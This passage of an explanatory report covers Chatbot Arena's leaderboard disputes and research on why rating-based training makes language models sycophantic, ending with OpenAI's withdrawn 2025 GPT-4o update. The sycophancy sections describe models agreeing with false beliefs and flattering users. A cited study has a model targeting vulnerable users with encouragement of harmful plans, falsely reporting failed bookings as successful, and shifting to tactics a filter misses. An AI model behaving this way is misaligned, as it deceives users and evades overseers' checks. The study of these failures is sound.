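In its reply to the paper, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their figures conflict. A summary box lists a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but real variants do differ in quality,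 so choosing the best one gains more than luck alone would. Arena considers this extra gain legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, though it is less clearly legitimate if one company gets 27 attempts and its rival gets one.

Arena also pointed out that the part of a score due to luck shrinks as new users vote. If a model's score is 18 points too high after 1,000 votes, it will be about 6 points too high after another 2,000 votes following release. The inflation is therefore greatest at launch, when the company advertises the score and the press reports it.

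Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can still gain from the noise by publishing the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, and that gap may reflect quality as well as luck.

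Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four Cohere variants on the main board, all part of their own experiment. They suspect smaller developers didn't know they could submit multiple variants.

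### Who receives the votes and the conversations

Private tests also give developers data. When a company runs its own model for Arena, it receives every request that users send to that model. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often make several of them.

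The two sides also disagreed about how much data went to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues reported that 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and Arena replied that open models received 40.9%. Arena's figure includes open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download and run although the developer hasn't published everything used to make them. Singh and colleagues counted those models separately, at 29.7%. The two categories total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

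To test whether Arena data helps a developer, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena examples making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. Each copy then answered the requests in ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
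|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues infer that the model adapted to Arena without becoming generally better. Arena objected that the win rate came from an AI judge marking 500 fixed requests, not from a public vote. The researchers had chosen this test, ArenaHard, because its ranking of models correlates at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's own requests. The exam score is also weak evidence that the gain was specific to Arena, since a model can get better at answering ordinary users without learning more facts. Still, 7.3% of the Arena requests Cohere received in December 2024 recurred word for word in January 2025, so a developer with plenty of recent Arena data knows some of the next month's requests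 in advance.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retiring models can distort scores because the mix of requests changes over time. Non-English requests rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model that Arena retired early would have had little chance to benefit from the increase. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others.

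### What Arena changed

Arena accepted some of these criticisms. Its current rules appear in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, and in its dated *Leaderboard Changelog*.

| Criticism | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies publish only their best variant | Companies may still test several variants, and may withdraw one before its test ends |
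| Some companies test far more variants than others | There is no fixed limit beyond Arena's capacity |
| Selection inflates the score at launch | Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new users have voted |
| Some models appear more often | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments; Arena improved its weighting of votes in July 2025 |
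| Arena retires models without notice | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |
| Private tests supply companies with data | Arena still shares conversations from these tests with the developer |

In its reply to the paper, Arena promised a "preliminary" label only for companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel, to be removed after 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted is broader, covering any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but it doesn't specify how many votes are needed to remove the label.

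Singh and colleagues most urgently wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit of perhaps three variants per company at a time. Arena did neither. Readers can now see that a launch score is uncertain, but still not how many variants the company tested to get it.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

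Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick model for the public to examine. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement of 8 April, quoted by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

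Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many kinds of variants and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Arena had no specific rule against customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental". But Meta didn't point out that the score belonged to a model the public couldn't download. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would typically add 10 to 20 points by chance. The drop to 32nd place suggests that tuning the model for voters had a much larger effect.

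Arena has since closed this gap. A company that wants a score at launch for a model first offered on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must do so within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that can alter a model's tone and format. Arena had deleted the sentence allowing this by October.

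### How length and formatting sway votes

The experimental Maverick combined several traits that can win votes without making an answer more accurate. Arena's 2024 correction for length and formatting, called style control, works by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

log-odds that A wins = (A's score − B's score) + w × (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

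The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Dividing by the combined length means that a 520-word answer counts as barely longer than a 500-word one, but a 40-word answer as much longer than a 20-word one. The computer estimates the weight w and the models' scores together from the votes. This works because the longer answer comes sometimes from one model and sometimes from the other, so the votes show how often length goes with winning. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

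Suppose, for illustration, that w, the weight on length, is 0.6 and one model's answers are always twice as long as its opponents'. Length then adds 0.2 to the model's log-odds, which raises its share of the vote against an equal opponent from 50% to 55%. Without the correction, the model would gain about 35 points, more than the gap between first and twelfth place in November 2026. Arena found that length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

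The 2024 correction didn't account for features such as emoji, warmth, a confident tone and flattery. A developer could therefore shorten its model's answers and still win votes by making them friendlier. The correction can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and the formula can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the length. Arena acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomized trials. In August 2025 it stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default, because style affected votes differently there.

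The layout of the page can influence votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias when it started counting these votes in May.

### How few votes can change the leader?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. Checking every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

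In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these change the scores much more than expected results do. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena votes, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to change which model ranked first. The searches, like those of Huang and colleagues, are approximate, so fewer changes might be enough.

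| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals that changed the leader (Huang and colleagues) | Reversals that changed the leader (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Vision Arena, for images | about 29,850 | 28 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena, for web design | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | Not tested |
| MT-Bench, judged by experts | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
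| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |

These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model never changed. The ranking was also harder to change when they took the margins of error into account. They then had to remove 29 Arena votes to change which models could plausibly be first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes, on average, when they required one model to overtake another by more than the margins of error.

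Careless voters can't explain the basketball result. When two competitors are almost equal, a few results will decide which comes first in any ranking of this kind. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because experts judged carefully chosen questions, but it also has only six models, so a near-tie at the top is less likely. The Arena result is best read as a tie between the two GPT-4 versions.

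Arena's text board now has 9.2 million votes, about 160 times as many as that dataset. The top two models in November 2026 were 7 points apart. If each had about 43,000 votes, the average for a model on the board, reversing roughly 400 votes would close the gap. That is many more than three, but only about 0.004% of the board's votes.

Removing a whole model can reorder much more of the ranking than removing a few votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and the 6.2% of the 57,477 votes that involved it, 28 other models changed places, one of them by ten ranks. Arena's decisions about which models to include and retire can therefore affect the ranking more than any handful of votes, just as adding near-clones can change a Borda ranking.

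### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wants to promote a particular model has to know which answer it wrote. Arena hides the models' names, but a 2025 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, including Arena's chief executive Angelopoulos, found that an attacker can often identify the model from its answer. Min and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Careless voters can also distort the rankings. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of votes with random ones, two models moved by as many as five places.

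According to Singh and colleagues, Arena automatically checks for bots and limits the votes from each network address. Since July 2025, it has used stronger filters to discard conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity. These account for just under 4% of votes. It also discards surplus copies of very common requests, which removes about 10%. In September 2025, it added a filter for users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Requiring people to log in would make it harder for one person to pose as many, but would probably also drive away some honest voters.

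Outsiders can't readily check how often people manipulate the leaderboard or how well the filters work. Arena removes suspicious votes before it publishes any data, as Singh and colleagues note, so the published data doesn't include the evidence of an attack. A filter for unusual voters may also flag people whose tastes are rare but sincere.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

According to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), Arena's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first half of 2026, from $30 million in January, and its clients get performance analysis and sample conversations that they can trace. A developer can use that information to serve people better, to climb the leaderboard, or both.

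Arena's paid service gives it a reason to avoid rules that its biggest clients would dislike, such as having to publish every failed variant. It also gives Arena a reason to protect its reputation, because clients would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusts. Neither Singh and colleagues' findings nor Arena's policies show that paying raises a company's score, and the practices the researchers criticized predate the paid service. But Arena could favour a client without altering any votes, because it decides which models to show, how many variants to accept and when to retire a model, and each of these decisions can affect the ranking.

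Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they can't count the model variants behind a winning score because the published data leave out private battles. An independent auditor with access to the full records could count them.

Finding another source of money might be hard. Yupp, a rival, also let people use models for free and sold the resulting evaluations. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs, but closed in March 2026 because it hadn't found a strong enough market.

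### Why keep an open vote?

Fixed benchmarks, an alternative to public leaderboards, can be distorted too, because developers can train on their questions, deliberately or by accident. IT之家 reports that in 2026 AI labs found their models scoring well by exploiting a test's rules without having the ability it was supposed to measure. Arena argues that fixed benchmarks also stop working once a model recognizes that it is being tested. Arena's users, by contrast, keep supplying new requests. Although Singh and colleagues found some repetition, more than 90% of one month's requests did not reappear word for word in the next.

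A company's private tests can draw on far more representative users than Arena's volunteers. But the company chooses the participants, the questions and the results it announces, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. If Meta had measured Maverick's appeal only in its own trials, outsiders could not have compared the advertised version with the released one. Arena could publish the battles and test the released model within days.

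Arena's critics want to repair the vote rather than abolish it. In slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues wrote that large-scale evaluation by users, "done right", can provide a valuable signal. But public voting's advantage over private testing depends on openness, and Arena gives up some of that openness when it lets a company test many variants under codenames and withhold the losing scores.

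## Why do ratings reward a model for agreeing with the user?

Arena corrects its scores for length and formatting, but voters can also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, even when this goes against fact or good judgement. For example, someone who suggests that unused muscle turns into fat might get a friendly explanation of how this happens, even though muscle does not turn into fat. If raters like such answers even slightly more than corrections, training on their ratings can make a model agree much more often.

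An answer that agrees with a user who is right is accurate, so researchers have to establish what is true, or at least what most people would accept, before they can call an answer sycophantic.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the first strong evidence that raters favour answers matching a user's stated views. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the company's HH dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

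Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that raters would choose an answer. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, and this preference conflicts with the preference for agreement only when the user is wrong.

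To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired a persuasive endorsement of each with an answer that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the endorsement higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction had no explanation, the reward model scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time. Much of that 95% may reflect higher scores for explanations in general, because the endorsements came with arguments and the unexplained corrections didn't. The researchers had also picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so an ordinary sycophantic answer would be less convincing.

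The study showed less clearly how much ratings had caused the sycophancy in finished models. All five assistants it tested were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" But selecting the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made two kinds of sycophancy rarer, while reinforcement learning made some kinds more common. The model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

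### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. They start with a request in which the user reveals a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can reveal which kind raters prefer. The researchers measure raters' bias on these mixed pairs as

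bias = average of ln(share choosing the agreeing answer / share choosing the correcting answer)

If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on enough of them scores agreeing answers higher than correcting ones, on average, by the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. When 62% of raters choose the agreeing answer in every pair with one of each, the gap is ln(62/38), or about 0.5.

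Agreeing answers can win most of the votes against corrections and still get a lower average reward, because the logarithm gives heavy defeats a lot of weight. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their votes against corrections, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1%, agreeing answers win 54% of the votes overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of the corrections. If the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is sure to favour agreement only when the bias is large compared with the errors in the fit.

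Training then amplifies the gap. From the formula that reweights a model's answers by their reward, Shapira and colleagues derive the change for a single request:

change in the rate of agreement = covariance of agreement and e^(pressure × reward) / average of e^(pressure × reward)

Agreement is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that e^(pressure × reward) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. At low pressure, the condition simplifies to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

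Take a model that agrees with a false belief half the time, and suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. At a pressure of 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to 2.72 to 1, so the model now agrees about 73% of the time. The result depends heavily on the starting model and on the pressure:

| Agreement before training | After, at pressure 2 | After, at pressure 5 | After, at pressure 10 |
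|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 23% | 58% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% | 99% |

A model that starts out giving correct answers, even when the user disagrees, is fairly safe from becoming sycophantic when training pressure is low, because it produces few answers that agree with a mistaken user for training to reinforce.

At high pressure, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the difference in average scores. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are outstanding and score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at a pressure of 0.5 training raises agreement from 50% to 55%. At a pressure of 2, training lowers agreement to 15% because it gives the outstanding corrections much more weight. A few flattering answers with very high scores could instead raise agreement.

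Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. Only the order of the scores counts, so even a tiny gap can change which answer is kept. If every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every correction, and the model writes each kind half the time, the highest-scoring of four answers agrees with the user 94% of the time.

### How often reward models favour agreement

The theory doesn't establish how common such gaps are, so Shapira and colleagues measured them on factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion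 parameters, then scored the answers.

Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so these reward models, which were trained on human ratings, scored the correction higher on most prompts. The result would be worse if raters simply rewarded flattery, but training would still push a model towards the user's mistake on many questions.

The researchers then had a second model answer each prompt several times and kept the answer with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

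The instructions to support the user may have made the answers warmer as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. The selection test partly addresses this problem, because its answers came from a model without those instructions and the measured gaps still predicted the direction of the change. A few prompts fit the theory badly, such as one where the user asks the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Commercial reward models are often much larger than the three in the study, so the 30–40% figure may not apply to them.

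### When the person who asked also rates

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also favour it because they share the belief and prefer answers that match their own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause makes the bias stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

Suppose 30% of people believe a myth. Believers choose an answer that agrees with the myth over one that corrects it 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 20% of the time. If believers ask about the myth and rate the answers themselves, the agreeing answer gets 80% of the votes. If randomly chosen raters judge the same answers, it gets only 38%, and the reward favours the correction.

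Arena voters rate answers to their own requests, and so do ChatGPT users who click the thumbs buttons, including those whose clicks were used in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If the conjecture is right, both groups are among the worst sources of ratings on questions that many people get wrong. However, the person who asked is the best judge on matters of taste.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, and existing data can't settle it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, come closest. The team, at Meta, used an AI grader to score how far each answer in three preference datasets validated the user's claim. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

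| Dataset | All claims | True factual claims | False claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their instructions, participants and variety of answers, and some subgroups are small. A clean test would require the people who wrote the requests and a group of strangers to rate the same answers.

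Much of the preference for agreement in these datasets was for agreement with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on such data may still learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong.

### Flattering advice gets higher ratings

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against, so a rater who is pleased by the advice has little reason to mark it down. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side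 in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical AI over eight rounds of chat.

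Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

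A company that ran an A/B test on these two versions would probably release the sycophantic one, since users rated it higher and said they were more likely to return to it. Part of the harm would fall on friends, partners and colleagues who never get their apology and whose preferences the test doesn't measure.

In one experiment, researchers labelled identical replies as written by either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies changed their judgement just as much. A warm tone didn't change the replies' influence either, so a developer can't reduce it by making the same flattering content sound more neutral.

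The experiments compared affirmation with criticism. The researchers had tried to write neutral replies, but participants often read these as approval. People may have rated the critical version lower because they disliked being told off rather than because they enjoyed flattery. In the live chats, nobody could establish who had been at fault, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they later did.

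Later experiments added a middle option. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming AI with one that offers several perspectives without taking a side, and in two of its studies with one that argues back. As its title indicates, affirmation from an AI also worsens how people experience talking to one another. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had people discuss their opinions with an objective AI, two sycophantic ones and an unmodified baseline. On a five-point scale, the objective AI scored 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one scored 4.47. Conversations with the objective AI were no shorter, averaging 3.57 exchanges against 3.28. A developer who counted only messages would therefore miss the dislike that shows up in ratings.

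### Some users mark flattery down

More flattery doesn't always bring better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the unmodified baseline had higher average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26) than every other version, including the most sycophantic one. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic, so people may like a moderate amount of agreement and find more of it off-putting.

Raters in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, went further. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, raters preferred the less agreeable answer more often than the more agreeable one, by 7.7 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the project's instructions for judging answers may have made people think more about values, whereas an Arena voter may just pick a favourite. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by changing whom they ask and how.

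*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% of the discussions raised serious concerns, such as the danger of validating harmful thoughts, and 1.3% described a loss of trust. One user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation." Others welcomed the support and compared it to established methods in psychotherapy. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, and a complaint on a forum doesn't enter the ratings unless the person who posted it also clicks thumbs-down.

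Users also can't mark a response down for flattery they don't notice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Training on ratings could therefore remove gushing praise but leave a model that agrees just as often in a more measured tone.

### Learning which users to flatter

So far in this section, the model has treated all users alike. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can tell users apart. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

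In one setting, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few gullible or dependent users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

This strategy earns a model trained on ratings the most approval, because the model can win over one group without losing the other. If the 2% switch from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, overall approval rises by two percentage points, and an A/B test would show an improvement. Someone reading a random sample of conversations might miss the problem, since 98 out of 100 would look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

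The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings and backfired in others. In a ticket-booking task, the model had learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the system had failed. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which was harder for the filter to detect.

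The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the users' weaknesses into the experiment, so the results show that this kind of training can produce targeting, not that any commercial model does it. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful when trained on such feedback. Using paid raters offers some protection, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share.

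### How sycophantic are current models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. These messages are much harder than everyday requests, and newer models have appeared since. Still, some developers have nearly eliminated this behaviour on the test, so it isn't an unavoidable result of training a popular assistant.

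The models gave in most often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, agreeing inappropriately in 34.2% of those cases on average, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A user who doesn't want to be corrected is also likely to rate a correction badly.

Many assistants now remember facts about their users, which can make the problem worse. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users and their profiles were artificial, so the effect may differ in size in real products.

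### Correcting the reward

AI judges that follow written rules can also reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human raters with such judges, because it traces the problem to human preferences. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained a small Llama model on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. The difference is modest, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

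Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the human ratings and subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − penalty × agreement

The penalty is just high enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the worked example it would be 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 73%. Among models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would produce. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what it learned from the ratings about clarity, tone and usefulness. But the method only prevents an increase, so a model that was sycophantic before training on the ratings remains so.

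In principle, each request needs its own penalty, but that would be impractical, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all requests that contain a false belief. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers. Sharma and colleagues got some of the benefit with a simpler method. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it, and the selected answers were less sycophantic.

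Penalizing a model for endorsing users' mistakes requires a reliable way to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the mistake. Suppose 10% of the beliefs that users state are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. A third of the flagged beliefs would be true, and the penalty would train the model to contradict users who are right.

Judging the answer is also difficult, because it can support a false belief by leaving out the main objection or by helping with a plan without questioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of examples, but it had notes on whether each claim in their test set was valid. A developer won't have such notes for millions of ordinary requests. Detection is also harder in training than in testing, because training rewards any form of agreement that the detector misses.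 Similarly, the filter on Williams and colleagues' booking assistant led it to discourage trips instead of lying about them.

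## What happened when OpenAI let user ratings outweigh its testers?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users in its A/B test liked but some of its expert testers had doubts about. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic, and it published two explanations within days. Most of what outsiders know about the staff who objected comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

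### How flattery got through the tests

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. They then tested these with some users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

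The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and better use of user feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead. If a model flatters half the time before training, training at a pressure of 5 would change that to 12% with the first weighting and 73% with the second.

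Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that the teams had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In both accounts, user ratings were at least part of the cause. Neither includes a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

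The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

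Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but never recorded it as a formal finding. But the difference matters because managers can more easily overrule a vague unease about tone than a specific fault that the model should avoid under the company's Model Spec.

OpenAI's managers considered whether testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. The company wrote that it released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

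### A rollback to another sycophantic version

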